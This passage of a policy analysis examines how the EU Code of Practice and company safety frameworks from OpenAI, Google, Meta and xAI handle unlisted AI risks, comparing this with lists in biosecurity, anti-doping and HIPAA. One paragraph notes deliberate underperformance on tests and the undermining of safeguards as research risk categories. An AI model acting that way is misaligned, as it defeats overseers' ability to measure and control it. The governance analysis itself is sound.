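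The Future of Life Institute described the same commitments more generously and gave no scores. It credited Google with promising to keep assessing whether severe risks might arise in other domains, and Anthropic and OpenAI with red-teaming and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Red-teaming and bounties are better at finding new routes to a known harm than new kinds of harm. For example, someone who wins a bounty for getting a model to explain nerve agents has found a flaw in the safeguards against a risk already on the list.

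Meta had the most definite process. It held workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes and promised to design new assessments if the workshops found any. Stelling and colleagues counted this as monitoring after release and scored it at 63 per cent, by far the highest. Meta had declined to sign the EU Code in 2025, so the Code's search clause probably doesn't explain its workshops.

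The clearest test of the Code's catch-all clause is the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in May 2026. It described "a variety of structured processes" for identifying systemic risks, but named only the four listed in the Code. If OpenAI had identified another, Measure 4.1 would have required it to explain in the framework how it would decide whether that risk was acceptable. Companies may remove material from the public summary to protect security or commercial secrets, but it's hard to see what secret OpenAI would reveal by mentioning privacy or mental health, so it probably found no other risks.

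Companies that copy a template may search even less. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) always selects the four specified risks and adds others only if they meet criteria much like the Code's. The August version listed five of the Code's examples of further risks, including concentration of power, but left out privacy, discrimination and mental health. The November version kept the broad headings, such as public health, but dropped the examples. However, METR told developers to set tiers for every selected risk, "not just the four key risks". The August version also asked them to explain in their model cards which risks they considered and why they excluded any. If developers did this, outsiders could judge whether they had searched seriously.

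A company may test for a harm without calling it systemic, as Anthropic does with social bias and OpenAI with emotional reliance. But a company can drop such tests without breaching the Code, so they don't show that the catch-all clause is working.

### OpenAI's promise to look for unknown risks

OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, went further than anything in the table. One of its five main elements was "seeking out unknown-unknowns". OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream and a continuous process for finding and tracking categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet recognised. Aleksander Madry, who led the team responsible, repeated the promise in a statement for the US Senate.

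OpenAI also asked the public for ideas. According to *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten people who suggested the best ways to prevent catastrophic misuse. One aim was to identify less obvious dangers. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry said this mattered because a company can carefully evaluate what is natural for it to check and still miss something important.

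The promise to search for unknown risks does not appear in the main text of the April 2025 revision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". The revised framework says that OpenAI will review its main list periodically or when it learns significant new information. It also promises more research on five capabilities that OpenAI had already identified. The first five entries in its change log explain the new criteria and categories but don't mention that the search has gone.

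A periodic review is a weaker commitment than a search, because managers only have to decide whether what they already know justifies changing the list. A search needs people assigned to look for something new, and they may spend months finding nothing. Such work is easy to cut when evaluators are busy with named risks, as the displacement view would predict. But OpenAI did not give this reason, and some of the work may have continued under another name.

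OpenAI did notice new dangers between the two versions. Deliberate underperformance on tests and the undermining of safeguards had no headings of their own in 2023, but both became research categories in 2025. Either the promised search or ordinary research found them. Both dangers could contribute to catastrophes, and the 2023 promise covered only dangers of that kind. OpenAI could therefore have kept the promise fully without looking for flattery, loneliness or unfair loan decisions.

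The difficulty of anticipating misuse may also have played a part. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for doing so as immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the tools and instructions people give them. They also say that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. But researchers have published a growing number of catalogues of AI harms, including some for chatbots and mental health, and a company could at least start by working through one of those.

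### Lists in biology, sport and medical privacy

Rule-makers in other fields have tried several ways to cover what a list leaves out. American oversight of risky biological research began with a narrow list. A 2012 federal policy covered work on 15 named agents and toxins, and only if an experiment might have one of seven effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. The list included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2003.

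A new policy in 2024 covered many more agents. It also added a category for pathogens with pandemic potential, defined by how widely they could spread among people and how severe an illness they could cause. Under it, a laboratory could not avoid review just because its dangerous virus wasn't on the list. In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His order named no agents and defined dangerous research by its possible consequences.

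Researchers have to use more judgement under broad categories than under a list of names. The 2024 policy dealt with this by having the institution and the government funder check the researcher's first assessment. Under the EU Code, the developer also makes the first assessment, but it can release its model without waiting for the AI Office to agree that no further risk is systemic.

The World Anti-Doping Agency has a catch-all that is easier to apply. Since 2011, its list has banned any drug that it does not otherwise cover and that no government health authority has approved for treating people. A chemist can't avoid the ban by inventing a steroid that isn't on the list. Athletes and officials only need to find out whether a government has approved a new drug, so they don't have to debate whether it is dangerous enough.

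This clause has two limits that matter for AI. First, it doesn't cover approved medicines, so it didn't apply to meldonium, a heart drug approved in several eastern European countries. The agency instead had laboratories monitor meldonium in 2015 without punishing anyone for using it, then banned it from January 2016. Second, the clause bans new drugs but doesn't help laboratories detect them. In 2003, before the clause existed, laboratories couldn't test for the designer steroid THG because they had never seen it, and American officials learned of it only because a coach sent them a used syringe.

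An AI rule could borrow both ideas. It could tie the catch-all to an easily checked fact, for example by requiring an assessment of any use that makes up more than 5 per cent of conversations with a model. Such a threshold might have prompted OpenAI to look earlier at how people relied on ChatGPT for personal advice. The threshold would miss rare but severe harms, so it would have to supplement the named risks. A period of monitoring without penalties could also help with harms that companies are reluctant to study because the results might be used against them.

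The American health-privacy rule, HIPAA, gives hospitals two ways to anonymise records. They can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, fax numbers and a final catch-all category for any other unique number, characteristic or code. Or they can have a statistical expert determine and document that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. The first method is simple to check, while the second can deal with unusual data, such as records of a disease so rare that the diagnosis alone might identify the patient.

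Hospitals may use either method, but an AI rule would need both, because an expert's general assurance is a poor substitute for a test of cyber offence. The developer would test for the named risks, and an independent expert would then have to state in writing that the developer had not missed another serious risk. This would address the main weakness of Measure 2.1, which is that the developer decides whether its own search was good enough. It would also cost more, and few people are yet qualified to give such an opinion.

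A hospital may not rely on HIPAA's first method if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. This stops hospitals from knowingly releasing identifiable records, but it gives them little reason to check whether records are identifiable. A catch-all clause that applied only to harms a developer already knew about would likewise give the developer little reason to look for others.

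### Who can change the lists

| List | Who can change it | Planned reviews | Changes to the named risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The AI Office encourages and facilitates revision | The AI Act sets no fixed date | None since July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Legislature | Yearly, but need not cover the risks | None since September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature | Yearly reports from 2028 | Adopted California's definition in March 2026 |
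| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | "Periodically" | Dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research in April 2025 |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | OpenAI | At least every 12 months | First published in May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Google | Continuing assessment | Added manipulation in September 2025 |

Companies have changed their lists faster than governments have. An American president can act as quickly as a company, but the repeal of Executive Order 14110 removed a list without replacing it.

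Quick revision can weaken a framework as well as extend it. Stelling and colleagues found that when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, some commitments became weaker without a clear explanation. xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version in August did not. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI had also promised in the draft that outside experts would test its safeguards, but in the final version it said only that it might give them fuller versions of its publications.

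The EU Code makes such changes easier to notice. Under Measure 1.3, a signatory must keep a change log that explains how and why it changed its framework. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think its methods are no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. A signatory can add a fifth risk at any time, but it can't remove any of the four while it follows the Code.

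OpenAI's safety advisers, senior managers and lawyers can propose changes to its 2026 framework, and the company presents important changes to two boards of directors for oversight. It promises to publish its reasons within 30 days. It may consult outside experts about risks but gives them no formal right to propose a change. A psychologist with good evidence that a model makes people dependent would have to persuade somebody inside the company or the AI Office.

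Yearly reviews are also slow relative to the pace of releases. If a company releases a model every three months, a harm that first appears just after a review could be present in four models before the next review. The search under Measure 2.1 could catch the harm sooner, because the developer must search before each release. A serious search would therefore do more than frequent revision to make up for a short list, so the lack of further risks in the companies' frameworks is more worrying.

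The next major revision of the European list may come from standards bodies. The AI Act lets developers rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to show they comply with the law. The standards bodies could keep the four risks, add to them or rely more on an open search. If they choose risks partly based on what companies already know how to test, they are likely to start with the same four.
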